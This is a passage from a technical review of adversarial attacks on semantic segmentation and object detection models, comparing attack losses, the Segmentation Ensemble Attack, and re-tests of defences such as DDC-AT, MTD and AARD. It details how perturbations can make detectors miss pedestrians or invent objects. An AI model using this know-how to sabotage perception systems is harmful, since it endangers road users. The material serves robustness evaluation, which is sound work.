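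With two classes, the norm of these derivatives is √2 · (1 − p), where p now stands for the probability of the true class. The norm is 1.40 for a pixel that the attack has already flipped, with p = 0.01, and 0.57 for a pixel that is still classified correctly, with p = 0.6. Suppose the attack has flipped 90% of the pixels and all pixels are equally sensitive to the input. The flipped pixels then contribute 0.9 × 1.40 = 1.26 and the others 0.1 × 0.57 = 0.057, so about 96% of the total comes from pixels that the attack no longer needs to change.

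The same thing happens with more classes. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) proved upper and lower bounds on the norm for any number of classes, and both bounds rise as the true class becomes less probable. With the 21 classes of PASCAL VOC (20 kinds of object and the background), the norm is between 1.01 and 1.40 for the flipped pixel and between 0.41 and 0.57 for the other.

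In segmentation, an attack can keep increasing the loss on pixels that are already misclassified without causing new errors. This is not a problem in classification, where the attack has succeeded once the single label is wrong. Gu and colleagues found that already misclassified pixels made up most of the total loss during an attack, so they measured progress by the share of misclassified pixels rather than by the loss.

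### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, splits the pixels into two groups at every step and weights their losses differently:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss of pixels still right) + λ · (loss of pixels already wrong), with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is zero, so only pixels that are still classified correctly count. By the last step λ is almost ½, so correctly and incorrectly classified pixels count nearly equally.

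Gu and colleagues found that keeping λ at zero throughout works badly, because once the attack ignores a flipped pixel, later changes to the image can make that pixel's label correct again. An earlier attack, Dense Adversary Generation, had roughly this flaw, and SegPGD outperformed it in their comparison. Raising λ also has a drawback, since it gives influence back to pixels that are already flipped. In the two-class example, λ is about 0.25 halfway through the attack, and flipped pixels again have 88% of the influence on it.

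Gu and colleagues also used SegPGD to generate images for adversarial training. With three attack steps per training image, PSPNet kept an mIoU of 13.0% on Cityscapes under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 4.0% after training with ordinary PGD. With seven steps per image, it kept 23.1% after SegPGD training and 22.8% after PGD training. At least on this data set, most of SegPGD's advantage in training therefore disappeared when the training attack was longer.

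*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the two groups with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. In the two-class example, the weight is 0.01 for the flipped pixel and 0.83 for the pixel that is still classified correctly. If one treats the weights as fixed during a step, the flipped pixels' influence on that step drops to 21% of the total.

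CosPGD's weight for each pixel changes smoothly as the prediction changes, whereas SegPGD's jumps when the pixel switches between correctly and incorrectly classified. CosPGD also works on tasks where predictions aren't simply right or wrong, such as estimating how far each pixel has moved between two video frames. On DeepLabV3, an undefended segmentation model, 100 steps of PGD reduced mIoU on PASCAL VOC to 6.79%, SegPGD reduced it to 2.69%, and CosPGD reduced it to almost zero. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD, but less robust after five or more. With CosPGD, PSPNet already looked less robust after three steps.

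### The losses in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Croce, who also led the work on RobustBench, and his co-authors developed the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), a counterpart to AutoAttack for segmentation. It runs three attacks with different losses and keeps the worst result.

One of the losses is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Here it compares the predicted probabilities p with the correct answer e:

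L = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(e ‖ m), with m = (p + e)/2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another. This loss never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, whereas cross-entropy is unbounded. The loss's gradient goes to zero as the probability of the true class goes to zero, so a pixel loses influence as the model misclassifies it more confidently. In the example, the flipped pixels still supply 64% of the gradient when their true-class probability is 0.01, but only 21% when it is 0.001.

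That property would hurt training, where the most confident errors need the most correction. Croce and colleagues tried SEA's losses in adversarial training and got no improvement over cross-entropy.

Masked cross-entropy computes the loss only on pixels that the model still classifies correctly. As in SegPGD with λ = 0, flipped pixels can return to the right label, and the attack may oscillate. It was still the strongest single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 settings, especially at large budgets. Croce and colleagues suspect that a large budget pushes flipped pixels so far past the decision boundary that they seldom return. At small budgets, many pixels stay near the boundary, and the Jensen-Shannon loss tends to do better.

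| Loss | Share of the pull from flipped pixels in the two-class example |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96% |
| SegPGD, first step | 0% |
| SegPGD, halfway | 88% |
| CosPGD | 21% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 64% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0% |

A lower share isn't always better, since the attack also has to keep the flipped pixels wrong.

### How to attack mIoU

An attack that minimises pixel accuracy may lower mIoU only slightly, because mIoU gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. But an attacker can't easily minimise mIoU directly, because researchers normally calculate it from the pixel counts of the whole test set, so the effect of changing one image depends on all the others.

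Croce and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on mIoU. For a class s, let TP be the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, FN the number that it misses, and FP the number of other pixels that it wrongly assigns to the class. The class has N = TP + FN pixels in total. Removing FP from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so

IoUₛ = TPₛ / (TPₛ + FPₛ + FNₛ) ≤ TPₛ / (TPₛ + FNₛ) = TPₛ / Nₛ

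The last fraction is the accuracy on class s. Averaging over the K classes, and splitting the correct pixels by picture i, gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σₛ TPₛ / Nₛ = (1/K) Σᵢ Σₛ TPₛᵢ / Nₛ

The right-hand side is a sum over pictures, so the attacker can work on each picture separately. Each correct pixel has weight 1/N for its class. SEA's third loss is masked cross-entropy with these weights. Croce and colleagues take N from the training pictures, so the attack doesn't use class counts from the test set.

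In the earlier street scene, with 990 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, each pedestrian pixel has 99 times the weight of a road pixel. If the model starts with every label right, flipping ten road pixels lowers the bound from 100% to 99.5%, while flipping the ten pedestrian pixels lowers it to 50%. The loss therefore directs the attack towards the pedestrian.

The bound can be loose. A model that labels the whole scene "pedestrian" has 100% accuracy on pedestrians and 0% on road, so the bound is 50%, but its mIoU is 0.5%. Even so, attacking with this loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks (SEA's three, SegPGD and CosPGD) in 15 of the 18 settings.

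### The shrinking budget and the greedy search

Croce and colleagues noticed that their attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. Raising the budget enough always brought accuracy down to zero, so the gradients were useful and the problem was in the search. They solved it by starting with too large a budget and shrinking it.

Each attack runs for 300 iterations. The first 90 use twice the permitted budget, the next 90 use one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 use the budget itself. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 can first range from 104 to 136, then from 108 to 132, and finally from 112 to 128. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack projects the image onto the smaller range and continues from there. On a robust PASCAL VOC model, this schedule almost always beat both 300 iterations at a constant budget and three 100-iteration runs from fresh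 starts. The gain was largest at 12/255.

SEA then combines its three attacks by choosing one for each image. For pixel accuracy, it keeps the attack that leaves the fewest correct pixels. For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. The PASCAL VOC validation set has 1,449 images, so there are 3¹⁴⁴⁹ possible combinations, too many to try them all.

SEA uses a greedy search instead. It starts with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole set, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack if this lowers the overall mIoU. It repeats this pass until no switch helps, usually after five to ten rounds. The search takes little time because it needs only the pixel counts for each image and attack. It may not reach the true minimum, so the resulting mIoU is still an upper bound on it.

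### What SEA found

Croce and colleagues compared the attacks on six models at three budgets each, with 300 iterations per attack. The table shows pixel accuracy followed by mIoU, and lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The fourth column shows the best result from SEA's single attacks, chosen separately for each measure. The robust models were adversarially trained from a robust backbone.

| Model and ℓ∞ budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Best single attack in SEA | SEA |
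|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC, 2/255 | 7.1% / 3.9% | 3.9% / 2.2% | 0.5% / 0.3% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| Robust PASCAL VOC model, 4/255 | 89.0% / 65.6% | 88.7% / 64.8% | 88.7% / 64.9% | 88.6% / 64.9% |
| Same model, 8/255 | 77.8% / 47.3% | 74.2% / 41.4% | 73.9% / 38.4% | 71.7% / 34.6% |
| Same model, 12/255 | 56.6% / 26.4% | 45.3% / 15.8% | 31.5% / 6.7% | 28.1% / 5.5% |
| Robust ADE20K model, 8/255 | 37.6% / 9.9% | 28.5% / 7.4% | 28.5% / 5.3% | 26.4% / 4.9% |

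The choice of attack hardly matters for the PASCAL VOC model at 4/255, the perturbation budget used in its adversarial training. At 12/255, however, the model's pixel accuracy under CosPGD is twice that under SEA. Testing with a weak attack is therefore most likely to give misleading results for perturbations larger than those used in training. The choice also matters less for models with no defence, since nearly all those in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* had already failed at 8/255.

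SEA has an advantage in this comparison because it runs three attacks of 300 iterations, while the other methods each run one. Only the fourth column matches the other methods in computation. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy alone lowers pixel accuracy 13.8 points further than SegPGD does, and adding the other two attacks lowers it another 3.4. At 8/255, the best single attack gains only 0.3 points and the combination another 2.2. SEA's lead therefore comes mostly from a better attack at 12/255 and from running several attacks at 8/255. Raising each of the three attacks from 300 iterations to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points.

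The fourth column doesn't isolate the effect of the losses either. SEA's attacks adapt their step size and shrink the budget, while SegPGD and CosPGD ran with a fixed step size and a constant budget, though Croce and colleagues chose that step size with a small search.

Croce and colleagues' results for CosPGD also conflict with those of its developers, Agnihotri and colleagues, who had found it much stronger than SegPGD. In Croce and colleagues' tests, CosPGD was the weaker attack in all 18 settings, leaving a higher pixel accuracy. Croce and colleagues had no published code to work from, so they wrote their own versions of both attacks and consulted CosPGD's developers. Croce and colleagues' CosPGD formula applies a sigmoid function to each logit separately, giving a value between 0 and 1, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use softmax, which converts all the logits together into probabilities.

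This difference could matter a great deal. Suppose the true class at a flipped pixel has a logit of 5 and the winning class 9.6. The pixel's weight is 0.01 with softmax but 0.70 with the sigmoid, so with the sigmoid it keeps most of its influence on the attack. If the code followed the formula, the comparison may understate CosPGD's strength. The difference wouldn't affect the result for SegPGD, which weights pixels differently.

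Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no black-box attack to detect defences that hide their gradients. Croce and colleagues left the design of an efficient one for segmentation to later work. They did try perturbations made on other models. On a robust ADE20K model at 8/255, perturbations from a less robust model reduced pixel accuracy to 63.1%, while SEA reduced it to 33.3%. Attacks this weak would be a poor check for hidden gradients. SEA's scores are most reliable for adversarially trained models, which seldom hide their gradients.

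### The collapse of DDC-AT

DDC-AT, a defence from 2021, was an early attempt to adapt adversarial training to segmentation. It adds branches to the network during training, and half of each training batch is clean images. Its developers released their models, which other teams could then attack.

Gu and colleagues ran PGD on the PSPNet version for PASCAL VOC at 8/255. Its mIoU was 28.5% after 10 steps and 10.5% after 100, so the model could still seem somewhat robust. SEA then reduced its pixel accuracy from 92.8% to 0.2% at 2/255, a quarter of that budget, and to zero at 8/255. SegPGD had left 3.9% at 2/255, so it too would have revealed the model's weakness if testers had run it for 300 iterations.

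Gu and colleagues didn't release the models they trained with SegPGD, so these were harder to check. For their PSPNet trained with seven-step SegPGD, they report an mIoU of 17.0% on PASCAL VOC under a 100-iteration SegPGD attack at 8/255. Croce and colleagues warn that this figure may be too high.

### "Trying Harder Pays Off"

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation: Trying Harder Pays Off*, suspected that weak tests had made segmentation models across the field look more robust than they were, because robust segmentation models seemed to lose almost no clean accuracy, whereas robust classifiers usually lose a good deal.

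Halmosi and colleagues attacked 22 adversarially trained models with ten attacks, using a perturbation budget of 8/255, and kept the most successful result for each picture. Four attacks came from an early version of SEA, which had no class-balanced loss. Two were new and used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, instead of PGD's fixed steps. The other four came from methods that look for the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify a given share of the pixels, and these perturbations were reduced to fit the budget where necessary. No single attack was the strongest against every model.

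Of the 22 models, four were trained with DDC-AT, eight with ordinary PGD and eight with SegPGD, all on PASCAL VOC or Cityscapes. The other two were robust PASCAL VOC models that Croce and colleagues had released. Halmosi and colleagues had to train the SegPGD models themselves, apparently with three attack steps per image, so they don't seem to have tested the stronger seven-step version.

Twelve of the models, including all the DDC-AT models and half of the SegPGD-trained models, were trained on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. The attacks reduced the pixel accuracy of all twelve to about 0.5% or less.

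Models trained only on adversarial images retained some robustness but performed much worse on clean images. On Cityscapes, the PSPNet trained with SegPGD kept 69.8% pixel accuracy under attack, but its clean mIoU was 31.2%, less than half of the ordinary model's 66.3%. On PASCAL VOC, the corresponding model kept 46.2% pixel accuracy under attack, but most of the correctly classified pixels were background. Background covers 74% of the pixels in the validation set, and accuracy under attack was 9.1% without it.

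The models from Croce and colleagues did much better. The smaller one had a clean pixel accuracy of 92.8% and kept 71.8% under the ten attacks. SEA alone had reduced it to 71.7%, although the two teams resized and cropped the pictures differently. The larger set of attacks found almost no weaknesses that SEA had missed in this model, so it would have been wrong to subtract another seven to ten points from its reported pixel accuracy. The disagreement is about whether pixel accuracy and the usual mIoU are the right measures.

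### Large objects and small ones

Standard mIoU pools each class's pixels across all test images before computing the IoU, so a large object counts for more than a small one of the same class. Halmosi and colleagues also calculated an image-wise mIoU, which scores each image separately and then averages the scores.

Suppose one test picture contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. An attack erases the small bird from the model's output and leaves 9,000 correct pixels of the large one, with no false bird pixels. The usual IoU for "bird" pools the pixels from both pictures, which gives 9,000/10,100, or 89%. The image-wise average computes IoU for each picture first, which gives (90% + 0%)/2, or 45%.

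| Model on PASCAL VOC | Usual mIoU, clean | Usual mIoU, attacked | Image-wise mIoU, clean | Image-wise mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, smaller model | 72.1% | 32.8% | 74.1% | 13.2% |
| Croce and colleagues, larger model | 73.5% | 32.7% | 75.1% | 12.9% |
| PSPNet, SegPGD training on adversarial pictures only | 23.3% | 5.9% | 36.1% | 13.3% |

On clean pictures, the image-wise score and the usual score nearly agree for both models from Croce and colleagues. Under attack, their image-wise score falls to less than half of their usual score. This puts them level with a PSPNet whose usual score is far lower. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the models learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. The predicted maps they examined fit this explanation. In one example, the attacks deleted small birds completely but left much of a large bird.

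However, they didn't group objects by size and measure the damage to each group, and the image-wise score can fall for another reason. Its formula includes an IoU of zero for any class that the model predicts but the picture doesn't contain, even if the prediction covers only a few pixels. If a model segments a bird and its background perfectly but adds three specks labelled "cat", "sofa" and "train", the average over the five classes is 40%. An attack that scatters specks could therefore lower the score without erasing any small object.

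The evidence for the size bias also comes from two models with similar training on one data set. On Cityscapes, the PSPNet adversarially trained with SegPGD had an image-wise mIoU of 22.7% under attack and a usual mIoU of 20.3%, so the gap was reversed. To measure the loss of distant pedestrians in street scenes directly, an engineer would need to group pedestrians by size and count how many the attack removes from each group.

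## Attacks on object detection

A segmentation model assigns one label to each pixel, so an attacker knows in advance how many labels there are to change. A detector starts with many candidate boxes, often thousands, and discards nearly all of them before reporting its results. An attack on the engineer's pedestrian detector has to get past this selection, and it can cause errors at every stage.

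### How a detector arrives at its boxes

SSD, a simple detector from 2016, is still common in robustness tests, including those in *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026). Its backbone and some extra layers turn the image into feature maps at several scales. Each position on these maps has a few candidate boxes of preset shapes, called anchors. One head scores each candidate for every class and for "background", and another predicts how far to move and stretch it to fit the object. SSD then drops low-scoring candidates and removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

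Suppose three candidate boxes cover one pedestrian, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the detector drops any box that scores below 0.5. Normally, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the first box and deletes the other two. If an attacker lowers the first score to 0.4, the detector still finds the pedestrian because NMS keeps the second box instead. The attacker has to push all three scores below 0.5 to hide the pedestrian, but only has to raise one background box above 0.5 to create a false one.

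The attacker can also raise the score of another class, so that the detector labels the pedestrian a bicycle, or shift the predicted position without changing the scores. Another way is to make NMS fail by moving the three boxes apart until they no longer overlap heavily. NMS then keeps all three, and at most one can count as correct. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also describes attacks on speed, which overload NMS by filling the picture with boxes for objects that don't exist. If NMS deletes no boxes, it has to compare every pair, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000.

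Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, can also fail at its first stage, which proposes regions that may contain an object. The second stage classifies and refines only those regions, so if an attacker suppresses the proposals around a pedestrian, the detector misses the pedestrian.

### What the attacks maximise

PGD needs a gradient, and some of these stages don't provide a useful one. The score threshold and NMS either keep or delete each box, so a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which boxes are kept, and a deleted box doesn't affect the output. In the example, an attack on the final output would target only the box with a score of 0.9 until the next one replaced it. Average precision doesn't provide a useful gradient either, because it changes only when a box appears, disappears, crosses the IoU threshold or swaps places with another in the ranking.

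Attackers therefore work on the raw scores and coordinates before NMS, as the adaptive attacks in *AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for self-driving cars, do. The usual target is the detector's own training loss. For a picture with K labelled objects, Li and colleagues write it as

L = Σᵢ l_cls(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + Σᵢ l_reg(b̂ᵢ, bᵢ)

where i runs from 1 to K, ŷᵢ and b̂ᵢ are the predicted class and box for object i, and yᵢ and bᵢ are the correct ones. The classification term can be cross-entropy, and the regression term can be the sum of the absolute errors in the coordinates. Many detectors add a term for objectness, the probability that a box contains any object at all. An attacker can lower objectness to make objects vanish or raise it to invent them.

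Li and colleagues use three attacks based on this loss:

- A_cls maximises only the classification term.
- A_reg maximises only the regression term.
- A_cwa maximises both terms with a weight wᵢ for each object: Σᵢ wᵢ · l_cls(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · l_reg(b̂ᵢ, bᵢ).

The weights in A_cwa depend on how many objects of each class the picture contains. If each weight is one divided by the number of objects in the class, one pedestrian in a street scene counts as much as ten cars together. Without weights, an attack could raise the loss mainly by disrupting the detection of the cars.

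As in segmentation, the loss can keep growing on objects that the detector already misses. Masked cross-entropy addresses this in segmentation by excluding misclassified pixels from the loss. None of the three detection attacks excludes missed objects, so stronger attacks may be possible.

The approach goes back to Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie, Wang and colleagues published in 2017 for both segmentation and detection. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as fooling a classifier on every proposed box. Zhang and Wang brought adversarial training to detectors in 2019. Their method, MTD, treats classification and regression as two tasks and generates training images by maximising the larger of the two losses for each object. CWAT, from 2021, instead trains on images made with the class-weighted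 attack.

### Re-testing the defences

Li and colleagues re-tested MTD, CWAT and AARD, which adds a network to recognise attacked pictures. They attacked PASCAL VOC pictures using 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, and chose a step size of ε/4 because it did more damage than ε, ε/2 or ε/10. The table gives AP50 for SSD. "Plain" adversarial training uses the unweighted loss L.

| Training of SSD | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | A_cwa |
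|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Plain adversarial | 54.8% | 20.7% | 37.7% | 20.3% |
| MTD | 55.3% | 19.6% | 38.1% | 19.6% |
| CWAT | 54.2% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 20.4% |
| AARD | 75.4% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

MTD and CWAT barely improve on plain adversarial training. On SSD, their largest gain over it is 0.8 points. On Faster R-CNN, neither beats it by more than 0.1 points under any attack, and both score about a point lower under A_cwa. All three methods reduce SSD's clean AP50 by more than 20 points.

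Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors. In Li and colleagues' tests, an undefended Faster R-CNN did even worse than SSD, with an AP50 of 0.2% or less under each attack. But they ran Faster R-CNN on 1,000 by 600 pixel images and SSD on 300 by 300 pixel images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of stages.

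AARD's fall from a claimed 41.5% to 0.7% under A_cls came from the step size alone. A step that is too long can jump over the best perturbation. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and the loss is highest at 125. With a step of 8, the value goes to 128, the gradient changes sign, and the next step takes the value back to 120. It keeps alternating between the two, however many steps the attacker allows. With a step of 2, it goes through 122 and 124 to 126 and then stays within 1 of the best value. In a real picture, all the values move at once and the gradient describes the loss only close to the current picture, so the gradient may already be wrong halfway through a long step.

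This can make any model look more robust, but probably not by 40 points. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier lost about 10 points when they replaced one full-size step with twenty small ones. AARD has another weakness. It trains different parts of the detector on clean and attacked pictures, and depends on the added network to tell them apart. When that network misses an attack made of small steps, the detector apparently responds much as it would without a defence. The scores fit this explanation. AARD's AP50 is within a point of ordinary SSD's on clean pictures and slightly lower under every attack.

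Li and colleagues found another weak test in panoptic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel and separates individual objects. Its usual score, panoptic quality, depends on how many segments the model finds and how well they fit. Daza, Pont-Tuset and Arbeláez had reported in 2022 that their attack reduced the panoptic quality of an undefended model, PanopticFPN, to 12.3%. A_cls at 4/255 reduced it to 1.5%. The fit component was 48.4% under A_cls, compared with 64.0% under the earlier attack, while the recognition component was 2.4%, compared with 14.6%. The stronger attack therefore lowered the score further mainly by making the model miss or invent segments.

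Li and colleagues took the 12.3% from the original publication without rerunning the older attack, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. Still, the 12.3% should have raised doubts from the start, because undefended models normally score close to zero under a good attack. The same publication reports 15.9% for an adversarially trained PanopticFPN. Li and colleagues couldn't check that figure because the original team had released neither its code nor the defended model.

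### Why A_reg looks weak

In the SSD table, the adversarially trained detectors have almost twice the AP50 under A_reg as under A_cls. This is partly because a box that has shifted by up to a third of its width still counts as correct under AP50.

For some detectors, attacks on the boxes do more harm when accuracy is measured at a stricter IoU threshold. Li and colleagues adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO, starting from a robust backbone, and attacked it at 4/255. Its AP50 was 49.3% on clean images, 40.5% under A_reg and 25.5% under A_cls. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, these scores fell to 31.6%, 17.0% and 15.1%, so disturbing the boxes did nearly as much harm as disturbing the classes. This wasn't true of FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors, which kept 28.0% under A_reg and 15.9% under A_cls at the same threshold. A robot arm needs accurate boxes to grasp an object, so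 a test at AP50 alone could miss the most important attack for that use.

### The choice of attack and the ranking

Lébé and colleagues tested detectors with six attacks: A_cls, A_reg, DAG and three from TOG. TOG is a framework by Chow and colleagues with separate attacks that make a detector miss objects, detect objects that aren't there, or mislabel them. The detector built by Lébé's group, LipSSD, is an SSD whose layers limit how much the class scores can change when the image changes. The group used an ℓ2 budget of 3 on 300 by 300 pixel images. Spread evenly, that budget changes each pixel value by about 1.5/255, so their results aren't comparable with those at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

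LipSSD's AP50 was 56.6% on clean images. It fell to 52.0% under the mislabelling attack, 37.4% under the vanishing attack, and 16.6% under A_cls. A tester who tried only the mislabelling attack would have concluded that the detector loses less than 5 points, although it lost 40 under A_cls.

Which detector ranks first can also depend on the attack. In a second experiment, Lébé and colleagues applied MTD training to an ordinary SSD and to a less tightly constrained LipSSD, and raised the ℓ2 budget to 5.

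| AP50 after MTD training | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | DAG | Inventing | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 64.1% | 16.8% | 33.3% | 15.1% | 32.6% | 33.1% | 38.4% |
| Constrained SSD | 61.2% | 13.2% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 36.2% | 34.7% | 53.7% |

The ordinary SSD scores higher under A_cls and A_reg, the attacks used in training, and the constrained one scores higher under the other four. Lébé and colleagues reasonably conclude that their constraint helps against unseen attacks. However, an attacker who knows the detector will pick the attack that lowers its score most. Under its worst attack, the ordinary SSD scores 15.1% and the constrained one 13.2%, so the ordinary SSD is slightly ahead by this measure.

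Lébé and colleagues also tested KITTI, a set of driving scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and an ℓ2 budget of 1. Spread evenly, a change of this size moves each value by only about a seventh of a brightness step. A_cls still reduced an ordinary SSD's accuracy from 79.8% to 22.9%, while LipSSD's fell from 76.8% to 65.3%. The constraint lowered clean accuracy by only 3 points on KITTI, compared with 22 on PASCAL VOC, but the budget was so small that the result is little evidence of how LipSSD would perform against stronger attackers.

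### Missed objects, false objects and small objects

AP doesn't distinguish a missed pedestrian from a misplaced box. To separate the errors, Li and colleagues used COCO's analysis tool on three adversarially trained detectors (Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR). The tool relaxes the scoring rules one at a time, accepting first looser boxes, then confusion between similar classes, then confusion between any classes, and finally false boxes on the background. The gain in AP at each step measures how much that kind of error had lowered it, and missed objects account for the remaining gap to a perfect score.

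Under A_cls at 4/255, all three detectors mostly missed objects or mistook background for objects. This partly reflects the choice of attack, because A_cls raises the classification loss, which covers the decision between object and background. A_reg would presumably have produced more misplaced boxes. The errors are still a bad sign for the engineer, because A_cls was the most damaging of the three attacks on these detectors, or nearly so, and a car may fail to brake for a pedestrian its detector has missed.

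Results were worst for small objects. COCO's "small" class includes, for example, a pedestrian 60 pixels tall and 15 wide. The table gives the main COCO score, not AP50.

| Detector | Small objects: ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, A_cls | Large objects: ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
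| Faster R-CNN | 24.3% | 15.0% | 5.6% | 52.6% | 40.7% | 22.2% |
| FCOS | 26.4% | 16.4% | 6.4% | 54.4% | 40.8% | 22.4% |
| DN-DETR | 19.4% | 12.5% | 5.3% | 62.0% | 49.6% | 26.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness on objects of a given size depends on its clean accuracy at that size. Their figures suggest that size also matters apart from clean accuracy. Under attack, the adversarially trained detectors kept 54% to 55% of their clean AP on large objects, but only 37% to 42% on small ones. Adversarial training had already lowered the detectors' clean AP by 20% to 25% on large objects and by 36% to 38% on small ones. Halmosi and colleagues suspected a similar bias in robust segmentation models, but had no breakdown by size to confirm it.

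These scores are averages over 80 classes, so scores for distant pedestrians could be higher or lower than those for small objects in general. Nguyen and colleagues list the lack of defences for small objects among the main gaps in the field.

### Detectors based on transformers

DETR, from 2020, uses neither anchors nor NMS. After the backbone, an encoder exchanges information between image positions. A decoder then uses a fixed number of learned queries, each of which produces either one box or "no object". During training, the model matches queries to true objects one to one, so it learns not to report duplicates. Attacks that exploit anchors or NMS don't apply to DETR, but attackers can still use the gradients of its scores and boxes.

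Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) noted in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* that the few existing studies of detection transformers (DETRs) relied mostly on black-box attacks or patches. They designed an attack that also uses the losses of the decoder's intermediate layers. According to *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), Nazeri and colleagues found all the DETR variants vulnerable, and their adversarial images transferred well between those variants but much less well to Faster R-CNN.

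Jayasundara and colleagues attack the encoder directly. For each position in the picture, the encoder computes attention weights that determine how much information it takes from every other position. The attack runs the detector once on the clean picture and selects the positions inside the boxes it finds. PGD then searches for a perturbation that drives the attention at those positions towards a corrupted pattern, without using the detection loss. One pattern, dispersion, spreads the attention evenly. If a position takes 70% of its information from one place and 10% from each of three others, the target under dispersion is 25% from each. The other patterns reverse the order of the weights, shuffle them, or move the largest weight to the least relevant place.

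The tests used COCO, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. Dispersion reduced the AP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1% to 0.97%. AFOG, a 2025 attack with the same budget and number of steps, had reduced it to 4.1%. DINO is a newer relative of DETR in which each position takes information from only a few sampled points. The best pattern reduced its AP from 56.8% to 1.44%, compared with 7.3% for AFOG. Random noise of the same size barely affected either detector. The attack also lowered AP without access to the target's weights. Attack images generated using DETR reduced the AP of a ResNet-50 version of DINO to 12.2%, and images generated using that version reduced DETR's AP to 12.4%.

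The comparison favours the new attack in one respect, because the 1.44% figure comes from the most effective of four patterns. Dispersion leaves DINO with 4.73%, and shuffling leaves it with 9.22%, which makes shuffling a weaker attack than AFOG. When dispersion was used on every detector, the attack beat AFOG on seven of eight. The largest detector, with over a billion parameters, was left with 11.6%, so size offered only a little protection. Jayasundara and colleagues also took AFOG's figures from the AFOG paper.

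They conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself. Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. An undefended DN-DETR kept an AP of only 0.1% under A_cls, which ignores attention and ran with half the budget, though with 20 steps instead of ten. The attention study did not test DN-DETR, but this result shows that an ordinary classification loss can reduce a transformer detector's AP to almost zero. The 4.1% that remained under AFOG may reflect the limits of that attack more than any special weakness of attention.

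Jayasundara and colleagues didn't test defended detectors, which would have been more informative. Under A_cls, Li and colleagues' adversarially trained DN-DETR kept an AP of 16.8%, compared with 14.8% for Faster R-CNN and 15.5% for FCOS. It is not known whether the attention attack would push DN-DETR far below the other two.

### Why detectors have no AutoAttack

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives three reasons for AutoAttack's popularity in testing classifiers: fixed settings, automatic checks for convergence, and a diverse set of attacks. No generally accepted test for detection has all three features. Li and colleagues fixed the settings of their three attacks, but all of them are PGD with different losses. A defence that hides its gradients could pass all three, and there is no gradient-free attack like Square Attack to expose it. Their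 twenty steps may also be too few, given how much the performance of robust segmentation models fell after the twentieth step. Lébé and colleagues used 40 to 100 steps.

Li and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks suit only classifiers. The DLR loss, for example, compares the logits of a single label, while a detector has a set of logits for every candidate box. AutoAttack also stops attacking an image after the first wrong label, which doesn't suit scenes with several objects, because an attack that has hidden one object can go on to hide the rest.

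Combining attacks is harder too. AP ranks the boxes from all test pictures in one list, and a false box lowers the precision only of correct boxes ranked below it, which may be in other pictures. The most harmful attack on one picture therefore depends on the attacks chosen for the rest. mIoU has the same problem, which SEA handles with a greedy search. A standard test for detectors would need a similar search, or a measure that scores each picture separately.

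Published attacks are also hard to compare for practical reasons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the attacks differ in the detectors and classes they target, the data they use (sometimes only part of a data set, or private images) and the number of queries they allow. Many teams don't release their code, and the released code often needs software versions that don't work together.

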